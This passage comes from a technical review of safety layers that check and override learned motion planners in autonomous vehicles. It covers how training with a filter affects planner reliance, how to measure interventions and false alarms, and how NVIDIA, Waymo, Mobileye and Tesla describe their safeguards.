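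The theorem applies if an algorithm converges to the best policy, but action aliasing can prevent a practical algorithm from doing so. The theorem is therefore consistent with the flat-reward problem. It also does not limit interventions. In the first example, a planner that always proposes 5 is optimal, although the layer corrects it every time.

No layer described so far is perfect in this sense. The same argument works for a sound but cautious checker, with "accepted" in place of "safe". Training can then find the best driving that the checker accepts, but nothing better. In the example, if actions up to 2 are safe but the checker accepts only those up to 1, the best reward drops from −1 to −4. If the checker never accepts passing a van, the planner can't learn to pass one.

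Oh and colleagues require the probability of failure to be exactly zero, which is difficult in real traffic. If the model allows other drivers to swerve into the car at any moment, Ω* may be empty, so a builder would have to exclude unlawful movements from the model, as Pek does.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. The robot is called "Car" but has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling third. It had to reach a goal between fixed pillars, or circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. They trained five agents per method and compared two approximate filters:

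- One filter used a neural network to estimate whether each proposal was safe. Its errors let some violations through, though fewer than with either of two methods without a filter.
- The other simulated the proposal followed by a fallback, and accepted it only if the robot would come safely to a stop. There were no violations in either task.

Final performance with a filter matched or exceeded that of the methods without one. In the circling task, agents behind the simulation-based filter also learned faster and finished with a higher reward than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that, without the filter, the reward for speed drives agents into the wall during training. In the goal task, the difference in learning speed was small.

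These results are encouraging for layers that check a fail-safe manoeuvre, but the tests used stationary obstacles and no traffic. Oh and colleagues do not establish how quickly learning converges with a filter in place. Their theorem does not cover the imperfect neural filters they used, so the good scores with those filters are an experimental result.

### Evidence from driving

The strongest driving result for training with a layer comes from a simulated three-lane motorway. In *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev trained a planner at Ford to choose once a second among 12 combinations of speed and lane actions, with up to 30 other cars nearby. A simple check replaced actions that left too little distance or time to a collision. Training always ended in collisions without the check, but with it the planner converged after about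 2,000 episodes and earned an average reward of −0.025 per decision, where the maximum was zero.

When the check rejects a proposed action, their algorithm learns from both the proposal and its replacement. It records the proposal as if it had caused a collision, and the replacement with its actual result. The planner thus learns that the proposal was bad without having to crash. It also learns the check's mistakes, because a harmless lane change that fails the check is recorded as a collision too.

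A planner can sometimes learn to drive on a motorway without a safety check. Wang's unfiltered planner collided in only about 3% of recorded scenarios. The Ford result may therefore depend on the algorithm and the amount of random exploration.

Nageshrao and colleagues also continued training after the planner had converged, using the proposals the check rejected. The number of interventions fell steadily over 30,000 episodes, whereas it stayed constant without retraining. Even with retraining it never reached zero, which they attribute to network errors and the rigid safety rules.

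In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated car that drifts, sliding its rear tyres as it follows a curved path. The planner chose the curvature to follow and estimated the road's friction, and a predictive filter corrected the curvature. Early in training, the filter made large corrections, but the car still strayed so far that the episode ended early. Later the corrections became smaller and the episodes longer. The reward did not penalise corrections, so the planner probably improved because accurate path tracking and staying within the limits required similar curvatures.

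The planner with the filter had a 41.7% lower mean heading error and a 26.0% lower mean sideways deviation than one that trained and drove without it. Training with the filter took 15% longer, at 19 hours and 15 minutes instead of 16 hours and 43 minutes. The filter was active both in training and in the final test, so the comparison does not separate its effect on training from its effect on driving. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the filter could be left out after sufficient training to save computing time, but they report no test of this. The early failures show that the filter did not guarantee safety even while active.

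Evidence from more realistic simulators is still scarce. In November 2026, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* reported far fewer safety violations with a shield that learns to judge whole behaviours instead of single actions. The experiments used variants of LogiCity, an abstract city simulator, and the paper leaves tests in the more realistic CARLA for future work. Some scepticism about such comparisons is also reasonable, because almost all the claimed improvements disappeared when Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier work on safe reinforcement learning under equal conditions.

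### How a planner comes to rely on the layer

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if it needs the layer to behave safely and successfully. They trained 880 agents and tested each with the layer on and off. The table shows the success rates in spacecraft docking for one learning algorithm, with a layer that simulates its fallback before it accepts an action:

| Task and training | Layer on | Layer off |
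|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, penalty for interventions | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum, agents trained with the same algorithm and type of layer succeeded every time in both tests. Dependence on the layer varied even between agents with identical settings, so a single training run is weak evidence about the method. A penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

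Agents became less dependent on layers that replaced an action only at the last moment than on layers that made small corrections earlier. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the agents exploring a greater variety of situations when the layer intervenes late. In a car, however, early and gentle corrections are more comfortable.

They conclude that training without any layer and penalizing safety violations works best. But they rank arrangements by performance with the layer off, which is the wrong criterion for a car that always drives with it on. Relying on the layer can even be useful. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the agent decides how long to hold each command. With the layer active, agents learned to hold commands longer, which cut the number of control steps by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 in pendulum, cart and quadrotor tasks.

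A planner's reliance on its safety layer matters because the conditions of the safety proof can fail, for instance when the sensors miss a truck. A planner that Wang trained with a safety filter collided in 29% of recorded scenarios when the filter was removed, almost ten times as often as the planner trained without one. If the layer failed completely in one scenario in a thousand, those failures would lead to about 29 collisions per 100,000 scenarios with the first planner and 3 with the second.

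### Removing the layer after training

If a planner learned to stay safe by itself, a manufacturer could save the cost of running the layer. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested this with a simulated point that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. During training, a barrier-function filter corrected unsafe commands, and a penalty discouraged the planner from needing corrections. They tried the filter and the penalty separately and together, in 1,000 random test environments:

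| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When tested without the filter, the planner trained with the filter alone did worse than the planner trained with neither the filter nor the penalty. Most of the safe behaviour that remained after removing the filter seems to come from the penalty, since adding the filter during training raised success by less than one percentage point. With random disturbances to the motion, the filter raised success more, from 87.6% to 91.7%.

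The method also worked on a real humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Yang and colleagues argue that noisy sensors make a filter hard to run on such a robot. But a humanoid robot is very different from a car, and even in the simple simulation, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Without the filter, there is also no guarantee. A car manufacturer can reasonably use this kind of training to reduce interventions, but should keep the layer.

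### Imitation-trained and end-to-end drivers

Most imitation-trained planners first run with the safety layer at deployment. Basic imitation learning never executes the planner's output, so the layer has nothing to correct during training. Training with the layer requires closed-loop simulation.

Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, analyse the harm that adding the layer only after training can do. In their example, the imitator makes a small error and the layer steers the car onto the hard shoulder. The human drivers never went there, so the imitator hasn't learned to return and stays on the shoulder for the rest of the drive.

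If the chance of such an error is 0.1% per step, the car spends an average of about 5 steps on the shoulder in a 100-step drive and about 20 in a 200-step drive. If the planner had learned to return within 5 steps, the averages would be about 0.5 and 1. Geiger and Straehle prove more generally that the imitation error grows at most linearly with the length of the drive if the layer is present in training, but can grow quadratically if it is added later.

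Training the planner with the layer, instead of adding it afterwards, made little difference in their experiment with recorded motorway traffic. The average distance from the human driver's path was 0.59 or 0.60 with the layer in training, depending on the version, and 0.60 with the layer added afterwards. The car never crashed or left the road in either case. Without a layer, the average distance was only 0.47, but the car crashed or left the road in 13% of runs. They measured the distances over only four seconds, which gives an error that grows quadratically little time to build up, so the result is weak evidence about longer drives.

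For end-to-end drivers, training with the layer also takes a lot of computing time, because the simulator has to render sensor data for every step. The layer itself adds to this time. Kochdumper and colleagues' exact projection would add about five days on a single computer over 10 million training steps, as in the original CARLA experiment.

Adding a layer to a finished planner can still work well. When Kochdumper and colleagues did this, the planner reached more goals, whereas the guard around TransFuser v6 reduced success in familiar scenes. A builder could also fine-tune an imitation-trained planner in simulation with the layer active. However, retraining can make previously safe scenarios unsafe, as it did in Guan and Li's experiments, so the builder would have to repeat the tests on ordinary driving afterwards.

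### A test for reliance

A builder can measure reliance in a closed-loop simulator by disabling the layer:

1. Run the planner through a fixed set of scenarios with the layer on, and record collisions and completed routes.
2. Repeat the same scenarios with the layer off.
3. If possible, do both with a comparable planner that trained without the layer.
4. Repeat the comparison for several training runs with different random seeds.

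The third step is necessary because switching off a layer that prevents collisions will usually make the results worse, even if the planner has not learned to rely on it. Reliance is the likelier explanation if the planner trained with the layer performs much worse without it than the comparison planner does.

Disabling the whole layer is a severe test, and partial faults are more realistic. The builder can hide one vehicle from the checker but not from the planner, or set the checker's assumed braking too high for a wet road. A planner that still brakes for the hidden vehicle provides some protection when the layer's information is wrong.

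## Measuring how often the layer intervenes

A working safety layer keeps collisions close to zero whether the planner behind it is good or bad. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang et al., 2021) showed this in simulation with planners trained on between 5 and 300 hours of human driving. Without the layer, the planners with little training crashed far more often, but even they had few collisions with it. A builder therefore has to count interventions as well to find out how good a planner is or how much the layer worsens the ride for passengers.

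### Five measures and what they leave out

Suppose a car drives for an hour with ten checks a second, and the software logs the proposed and the executed action each time. In 360 of the 36,000 cycles, or 1%, the two differ. That could be a single stop of 36 seconds or 360 separate jolts of a tenth of a second, and the percentage is the same for both. Each of the usual measures has a gap of this kind:

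| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Share of cycles with an intervention | Whether the cycles form one long episode or many short ones |
| Episodes per hour or per kilometre | How long each episode lasted and how hard the car braked |
| Size of the correction | How often corrections happened |
| Time under the fallback controller | Corrections made while the planner stayed in charge |
| Share of interventions that were necessary | How many interventions there were in total |

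Counting episodes requires a rule for merging them. If the layer brakes for 0.3 seconds, accepts one proposal and brakes again, the log contains two episodes, but a passenger feels one. A builder could merge interventions less than two seconds apart, as long as they state the rule in the report.

The largest corrections are more informative than the average correction size, which can be misleading. A barrier-function filter may change the acceleration by 0.01 m/s² in half of all cycles without anyone noticing. Three seconds of full braking at 8 m/s² adds only 0.007 m/s² to the average over an hour of driving.

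How long a vehicle spends under the fallback depends partly on the rule for handing back control. In Jäger and colleagues' earlier tests, the delivery robot's fallback kept control for at least 12.45 seconds each time it took over, however brief the danger had been.

Masking prevents the planner from proposing a forbidden action, so the log contains no interventions. The builder can also have the planner choose from the full list of actions, without executing that choice, and count the cycles in which the choice was forbidden.

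### From a rejection rate to false alarms per hour

A false alarm is an intervention against a proposal that was in fact safe. If the checker runs f times a second and wrongly rejects a safe proposal with probability p, the expected number of wrong rejections per hour is

3,600·f·p

At ten checks a second and p = 1 in 10,000, the checker raises an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the errors are independent, the car brakes for no reason about every 17 minutes, even though the checker is right 99.99% of the time. To average one false alarm per 1,000 km at 50 km/h, p has to be about 1.4 in a million, because the car makes 720,000 checks in the 20 hours it takes to drive that distance.

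In practice the errors are not independent, because whatever causes one usually lasts longer than a tenth of a second. A car park missing from the map, or a right-of-way rule that nobody programmed, is still missing in the next cycle. The predictions also overlap. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu et al., 2025) checks plans that reach three seconds ahead, so one misjudged situation produces a run of alarms.

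If a false rejection lasts two seconds on average, or 20 cycles, then 3.6 rejected cycles an hour are only one episode every five and a half hours. The target of one episode per 1,000 km also becomes easier to meet, because it allows about 28 rejected cycles in a million. But each episode is much worse, because two seconds of full braking reduce the speed by 16 m/s, compared with less than 1 m/s for a tenth of a second.

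Braking only after two failed checks in a row does little to reduce false alarms when errors come in runs. If errors were independent, this rule would reduce wrong rejections from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, but if 95% of wrong rejections are followed by another, it removes only one false alarm in twenty. Waiting for a second failure is also unsafe, because the proof by induction requires the layer to act on the first.

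For the same reason, an hour of driving provides far fewer than 36,000 independent observations. Xiong and colleagues resample whole scenes instead of single frames when they calculate the uncertainty of their results. A builder should likewise resample whole drives, preferably on different routes, since a car that passes the same unmapped car park every day may brake there every day.

Rare false alarms take a lot of driving to measure. If they occur at random, on average once per 1,000 km, a car has a 5% chance of covering 3,000 km without one. A builder who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 km therefore needs about 3,000 km without a false alarm, or 60 hours at 50 km/h.

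### Testing whether an intervention was necessary

In a simulator, the builder can remove one intervention and see what happens:

1. Save the complete scene at the moment the layer first overrides the planner, including the planner's memory of the last few seconds.
2. Restart from there and execute the planner's proposals, while the checker keeps running without any effect on the car.
3. Reactivate the layer once the checker accepts a proposal again.
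4. Record whether the car collided, how close it came to other road users, and how much time it gained.

For example, in Guan and Li's red-light scene, the car would have crashed without either of the first two interventions.

One rerun is often not enough to tell whether an intervention was necessary. Suppose the builder repeats the van example 1,000 times, with oncoming cars coming over the crest at realistic intervals, and 20 runs end in a head-on collision. The intervention was unnecessary in 98% of the runs, but a 2% chance of a head-on collision is too high a risk to take to pass a van. The share of reruns that end in a collision is therefore more useful than labeling the intervention "necessary" or "unnecessary". The other traffic has to react realistically in these reruns, because replayed cars don't react to the automated car and so make interventions look more necessary than they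 were.

Another approach is to stage a scene that is harmless by design, so that every emergency stop in it is a false alarm. *Synergistic Simplex* did this with an obstacle in the next lane. The version with lane information completed more routes than the version without it, and in many cases it only released the throttle instead of making an emergency stop. With staged scenes, nobody has to judge afterwards whether a stop was necessary, but they reveal only the kinds of false alarm that the builder thought of.

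*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl, Eicher and colleagues, 2020) defines a time window in which the checker may reject a trajectory. The window opens when another vehicle, assumed to be able to stop instantly, comes within the ego vehicle's braking distance. It closes when even full braking would no longer prevent a collision if the other vehicle held its speed. A rejection before the window opens counts as a false alarm, and a failure to reject after it closes counts as a miss.

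If the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s², the window opens at a gap of 25 metres and closes 1.9 seconds later, at about 6 metres. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that this is generous.

The window can also be too strict at its early end. At a gap of 28 metres, a layer that plans every half-second has to reject a proposal to hold the speed. The car would need 35 metres to stop, 10 for the half-second and 25 for braking, but would have only 34 if the leader braked fully. The test would count this intervention as a false alarm, although the safety proof depends on it. A builder should therefore assess separately whether the intervention prevented a collision in this scene and whether the guarantee required it.

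### Logging the layer silently before it may act

Before giving the layer control of the brakes, a manufacturer can run it silently on real roads. The checker receives live sensor data and the planner's proposals while a human or an older system drives. The log records each rejected proposal, the constraint it violated and the manoeuvre the layer would have executed. Engineers can sort the alarms by cause, as Pek did for the 101 checks that failed while a human was driving.

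Stahl and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on recorded data from a full-size autonomous race car. The car had driven stably and kept generous distances, so any alarm would probably have been false, and the checker raised none. Because a checker that never raises an alarm would also pass this test, they also used 32 artificial dangerous scenarios, all of which the checker classified correctly. For a full validation, they recommend running the silent test live on the vehicle.

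Engineers can also use silent logs to find dangers the layer missed. Whenever the human driver brakes hard, they can check whether the layer would have braked too.

The main weakness, as in any open-loop test, is that the planner's proposals don't affect the car's motion. Its rejection rate will probably be higher once it drives and its small errors add up. The log is also unreliable just after an alarm, because the layer would have slowed the car and changed what followed. Silent running can't show how drivers behind would react to the braking, or whether the planner would cope after regaining control. Testing either requires a closed-loop simulator or a closed track.

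### A motorway study and a junction study without intervention rates

Many driving studies report collisions and goals reached, but not how often the safety layer intervened. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) used highD, a set of traffic recordings from German motorways. The researchers removed one car from each scene of about 12 seconds, and a reinforcement-learning planner had to reach that car's final position. The planner could keep its lane or change to the left or right. A mask removed every option that conflicted with the lawful movements of other vehicles, and if no option was left, a verified cruise controller took over.

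They trained two types of network, a plain one and one with a memory of earlier states:

| Training and test | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Without the layer, plain network | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Without the layer, network with memory | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| With the layer, plain network | 0.0% | 75.4% |
| With the layer, network with memory | 0.0% | 87.5% |

In scenes this short, a collision rate of about 1% means a crash roughly every 20 minutes. The planners trained without the layer also give a cleaner measure of how much it hinders them from reaching the goal, because the same networks were tested with and without it. With the layer added, they had no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of scenes, so the layer lowered their success rate by 8 to 10 percentage points.

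All the planners drove at almost the same average speeds as the human drivers. This suggests that the layer did not slow traffic much, but it doesn't show how often the cruise controller took over, which the paper doesn't report. The recorded drivers sometimes violated the safe distance, so even a planner that imitated them perfectly would trigger interventions.

The layer had a much higher cost in city traffic, as Krasowski's dissertation already indicated. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) used recordings from three junctions in Aachen. The planner chose among 63 combinations of lane, direction and acceleration. Its fail-safe plan was either to brake to a standstill or to accelerate out of the junction and then stop. The table shows the share of goals reached, with collisions in brackets:

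| Active checks | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lanes only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junctions only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.0%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

With both checks active, the car failed to reach its goal in more than two thirds of the scenes. The true failure rate may be higher, because the researchers left out a fourth junction where the protected car mostly just stopped. They also excluded pedestrians and cyclists.

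The paper doesn't report how often the fail-safe plan took over, although the software detected every takeover during training and subtracted 10 points from the reward each time. Without that count, a reader can't tell whether the car missed its goals because of frequent emergency stops or because the planner had learned to wait.

Both studies also exclude collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause, such as another car hitting it from behind. This is consistent with legal safety, but unnecessary braking can lead to rear-end collisions. Because the replayed drivers could not react, counting all such collisions would overstate how many the layer would cause in real traffic. A builder should still report them separately.

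### Two learned planners on public roads

Vitelli and colleagues put an imitation-trained planner on the streets of San Francisco. Their layer checks whether each trajectory is drivable, obeys the traffic rules and avoids the predicted positions of other road users. If not, the car follows the most similar trajectory from a set of simple candidates that pass the same checks. In simulation, the layer changed the number of events per 1,000 miles as follows:

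| Event | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Unusually, the layer made the ride both smoother and safer, but it also increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. Some collisions remained because the layer accounts only for other drivers' predicted movements, not everything they could lawfully do.

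On more than 150 miles of public roads, with safety drivers on board, the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. That could mean a 2-second episode every 25 seconds on average or a 20-second episode about every four minutes, which passengers would experience very differently.

It is also unclear how much of the 7.9% was necessary for safety. In simulation, the main causes of intervention included trajectories that left the road or hit a predicted road user, and steering that was too jerky. The limits on acceleration and jerk were partly for comfort, so some interventions probably corrected trajectories that were uncomfortable but not dangerous.

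*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner that generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories and then filters them. The filter keeps a candidate if the car could follow it for one second and then brake firmly without coming within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead. A network trained on human driving in Las Vegas then picks the best of those that remain.

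On 3,000 test scenes, the filter reduced the collision score from 0.003 to 0.001 and the tailgating score from 0.017 to 0.006. Progress fell from 0.986 to 0.971, on a scale where the human driver's progress is 1. If the collision score is the share of scenes with a collision, such scenes fell from about nine to three, and counts this small are weak evidence for any conclusion.

The road test was even smaller. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the human driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only in areas where this was mandatory. Even if the filter had made no difference, the chance of no takeovers for undesired behaviour on the shorter drive would have been about one in five.

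These results do not include how often the filter changed the planner's choice. Phan-Minh and colleagues could measure this by also scoring the candidates that the filter removes and counting how often the planner would have chosen one of them.

### Correcting earlier to avoid emergency stops

A builder can reduce emergency stops by correcting the plan earlier. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) do this for robots whose layer checks the motion several times during each action. In the basic version, an action may start safely and still trigger a fail-safe stop halfway through. The proactive version checks the whole action, with a fail-safe manoeuvre attached, before the robot starts it. If the check fails, this version either tries random actions until one passes or moves the target point closer to the robot. The ordinary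 layer keeps running, so the safety guarantee still holds.

For a simulated robot arm reaching for targets near a person, random replacement and projection both reduced fail-safe stops from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%. Random replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it slightly. In simulated tasks with a mobile robot, projection again worked well, but random replacement often found no action that passed verification. A penalty for fail-safe stops was harder to tune. A small penalty had no effect, and one ten times larger made the robot put avoiding such stops above everything else.

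The 0.25% figure counts only fail-safe stops. Proactive corrections are also interventions, since they replace the planner's action, so the total number of interventions may not have fallen. Replacing emergency stops with gentle early braking could still be worthwhile for passengers.

A car that corrects early will sometimes respond to dangers that would have disappeared by themselves. Pek's layer avoids these unnecessary corrections by waiting until the last moment. A builder comparing early and late correction should report gentle corrections and emergency stops separately.

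### Setting the threshold of a learned risk monitor

A verified checker must never accept an unsafe plan, so its builder can't reduce false alarms by letting it miss a few dangers. A learned monitor allows this tradeoff. Xiong and colleagues' RiskMonitor is a small network that estimates the probability of a collision from the internal data and predictions of an end-to-end planner. The car brakes when the estimate exceeds a threshold, and lowering the threshold catches more collisions but causes more false alarms.

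The RiskMonitor tests used four planners and nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. A human drove the car in these recordings, and a "collision" means that a plan came within 1 metre of a road user's recorded position. Consecutive alarms count as one, which is false if no collision occurs during them or in the next three seconds. With one false alarm every two minutes, the better version of RiskMonitor detected only 34% to 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner. It detected 71% to 84% with one false alarm every 30 seconds.

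Either rate would be too high to tolerate in a car. Xiong and colleagues note that 50 minutes of test data are too short to measure a more realistic rate, such as one false alarm an hour. A monitor that averaged one an hour would have a 43% chance of raising none in 50 minutes.

In a second test, the monitor could trigger braking in simulated emergencies. One planner's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%, compared with 33.3% under a simple rule that brakes when the planner's own predictions overlap. This shows that the alarms often come early enough to be useful. But every scene was dangerous by design, and the car kept braking until the end of the run, so false alarms carried almost no penalty.

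A threshold chosen on such data would not carry over to ordinary traffic. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of dangerous plans and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If half of all plans are dangerous, 89% of its alarms are correct. If 8% are dangerous, roughly as in nuScenes, 41% are correct. If one plan in 10,000 is dangerous, fewer than one alarm in a thousand is correct. A learned monitor is therefore better suited to triggering a slight slowdown, while a verified checker underneath decides on emergency braking.

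### Why rates from different papers cannot be ranked

The published rates look comparable because most of them are percentages:

| Source | Rate | What it counts | What proposed the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pek | 1.6% of checks | Failed checks, without any braking | A human driver near Munich |
| SanDRA | 4–8% of time steps | Use of the fallback, without traffic rules | A language model on a simulated motorway |
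| Vitelli and colleagues | 7.9% of driving time | Time under the fallback | An imitation-trained planner in San Francisco |
| Thumm and colleagues | 2.5% of steps | Fail-safe stops, without proactive correction | A learned planner for a robot arm |

The length of a step alone can change how systems rank by intervention rate. Suppose a layer intervenes for one second in every minute, or 1.7% of the time. If the planner decides only every 3.5 seconds and each intervention affects one decision, the layer intervenes in 5.8% of decisions.

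The intervention rate depends as much on the planner and the traffic as on the layer. A careful planner on an empty road rarely needs correcting, and a layer that accepts everything never intervenes. A low intervention rate is therefore a good sign only if the collision rate is also low. Several recent papers, including the one on the TransFuser v6 guard, report collisions but no intervention rate.

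Comparisons within one project are much more reliable, because a builder can run two versions of the layer with the same planner, scenes and random seeds. Any difference then comes from the layer and its effects on the drive.

### A minimum report

A builder can calculate most of the following from a log with one row per cycle, plus a second set of runs without the layer:

1. The planner, the version of the layer, the time between checks, and whether the planner trained with the layer.
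2. The hours and kilometres driven, the type of traffic, and whether other road users could react.
3. Intervention episodes per hour and per 100 km, with the rule for merging them.
4. The median and longest duration of an episode, and the hardest braking and steering.
5. The share of time under the fallback, with emergency stops counted separately.
6. The causes of the interventions, such as short gaps, sensor uncertainty, missing map data or a solver that ran out of time.
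7. The share of interventions that were necessary, with the method used to judge this and the number examined.
8. Collisions, goals reached and travel time in the same scenes with and without the layer, including crashes in which another car hit the ego vehicle from behind.
9. A margin of error for each rate, calculated from whole drives.

Judging whether an intervention was necessary takes the most work, since each one needs several reruns or an engineer's attention. If there are too many to judge, the builder can examine a random sample. If half of 200 sampled interventions turn out to be necessary, the margin of error is about plus or minus 7 percentage points, provided that the interventions come from separate situations.

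## Safety layers in production vehicles and the evidence they need

Several companies now run a checker or a second planner beside a learned planner on public roads. Their documents describe these designs in general terms, so it is often hard to tell whether the proof by induction would apply. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) found that developers in the field often limited learned methods to higher-level choices, such as which manoeuvre to perform, and kept a conventional planner underneath as a safeguard. In the newer systems from NVIDIA and Waymo, learned models propose the trajectory itself, so safety depends more on the check.

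### NVIDIA's two stacks in Mercedes cars

A driving stack is all the software from perception to control. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA uses an end-to-end stack for core driving and a parallel "classical" stack for redundancy and guardrails. The new S-Class, which NVIDIA described in January 2026, has the same combination.

A diagram in a product brief from NVIDIA (2025) shows the car's controls receiving either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. This is the Simplex architecture in outline, but the safety proof depends on the rule for choosing between the two plans. According to TechInformed (2026), Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" goes back to the simpler system when confidence is low. The proof requires a different test, because a network that has missed a truck may assign high confidence to a path straight through it. NVIDIA's descriptions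 don't establish that the evaluator also applies that test.

Huang has a good reason for keeping the classical stack. He said of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models, that "we don't know what it can't do" (Hawkins, 2026, *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*). He argues that established engineering processes make the classical stack easier to verify. But the stack isn't small. An older NVIDIA safety report describes driving software that runs more than 20 neural networks at once. If the classical stack in the CLA descends from that software, its planner may follow rules while its perception is still learned.

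In June 2026 NVIDIA described the guardrails in its Halos operating system as deterministic, rule-based functions, giving automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning, blind spot monitoring and collision warning as examples. Only emergency braking necessarily changes the car's motion, and warnings are useless in an empty robotaxi. Neither this description nor the 2025 brief mentions Safety Force Field, the only NVIDIA method in this area with a proof.

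The CLA also has its driver as a safeguard. NVIDIA markets its system as "Level 2++", an informal label for advanced Level 2 driver assistance, which requires the driver to supervise and take over when necessary. A good safety record in the CLA would therefore be weak evidence that the same safety layer is adequate for a Level 4 car, which drives itself within set conditions and can't count on a human driver.

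### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system that checks every trajectory the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The system acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo considers the layer essential because it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end network reaches its decisions.

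However, the validation layer itself uses AI techniques such as reinforcement learning. Fixed physical limits are easy to verify, unlike a learned judgement about whether another driver will yield. The description doesn't separate these two kinds of check, so an assessor would first have to ask which rejections depend on a neural network. It also omits what the car does after a rejection.

Waymo's 200 million miles are much stronger evidence than any simulation discussed so far, but they are evidence about the whole car. The crash record cannot show whether the safety layer prevented thousands of collisions or almost none.

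### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye has published RSS, a formal rule for driving decisions, but the rule can't help if the components that apply it fail. To handle such failures, Mobileye uses a scheme called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, summarized in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025). The primary system proposes an output, the guardian checks it, and the fallback supplies a replacement if the guardian rejects it.

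In a design with a primary system, a guardian and a fallback, a dangerous output requires at least two of the three to fail. If the guardian wrongly rejects a good plan, the car is still safe as long as the fallback works. If the primary system fails, the output is dangerous only if the guardian misses the error or the fallback also fails. A simpler design would brake whenever any of three sensor systems triggered it, but this would roughly triple unnecessary braking.

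Mobileye also has a standard for judging the result, set out in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024). It requires a failure rate no higher than that of human drivers and, separately, the elimination of unreasonable risk. The second requirement matters because a low average failure rate can hide a fault that recurs in one situation. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want each company to be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

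In March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD assessed Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4. Mobileye (2026) calls this a certification in its headline and a formal recommendation in the text. According to S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system*, the audit covered safety governance and conformity with the EU's Regulation 2022/1426. The audit is useful evidence that Mobileye manages safety in an organized way, but it doesn't prove anything about the guardian's decisions.

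### Tesla and the case against a second stack

Hawkins, a journalist, describes Tesla as relying exclusively on end-to-end neural networks. This description is not Tesla's own argument, and it doesn't rule out a separate emergency-braking function.

There is still a serious engineering argument against a second stack. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a comparison of architectures for automated driving, points out that two different perception systems constantly disagree in ways that don't matter. In one design, such disagreements can trigger the fallback and stop the car. For example, if one system places a parked car 3 metres from the planned path and the other places it 3.2 metres away, a layer that compares the two object lists could raise an alarm, although the plan is safe on either estimate.

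Checking the plan against each system's list separately is better than removing the second system, because differences between the lists then matter only if they affect the plan. False alarms still occur when one system reports an obstacle that isn't there.

The companies' descriptions compare as follows:

| | What the layer checks | After a rejection | Proof | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
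| NVIDIA | The end-to-end plan, with an evaluator and guardrails | A fallback plan controls the car | None given for Halos | None given |
| Waymo | Every proposed trajectory, against physical limits and traffic law | A "backstop", not described further | None given | None given |
| Mobileye | The primary system's output | The fallback's output replaces it | For the RSS rule, not for the complete system | None given |

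These are all engineering descriptions. A formal guarantee would also need a precise switching rule, a model of the car and traffic, and a proof that connects them. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) does this for a car that has to pull over. Its logic includes a construct for running one controller while a stated assumption holds and then switching to another. The paper proves a strong and a weak guarantee for such a layered design. A manufacturer could use the same approach to state which guarantees still hold after an assumption fails.

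### What benchmark scores and test hours can support

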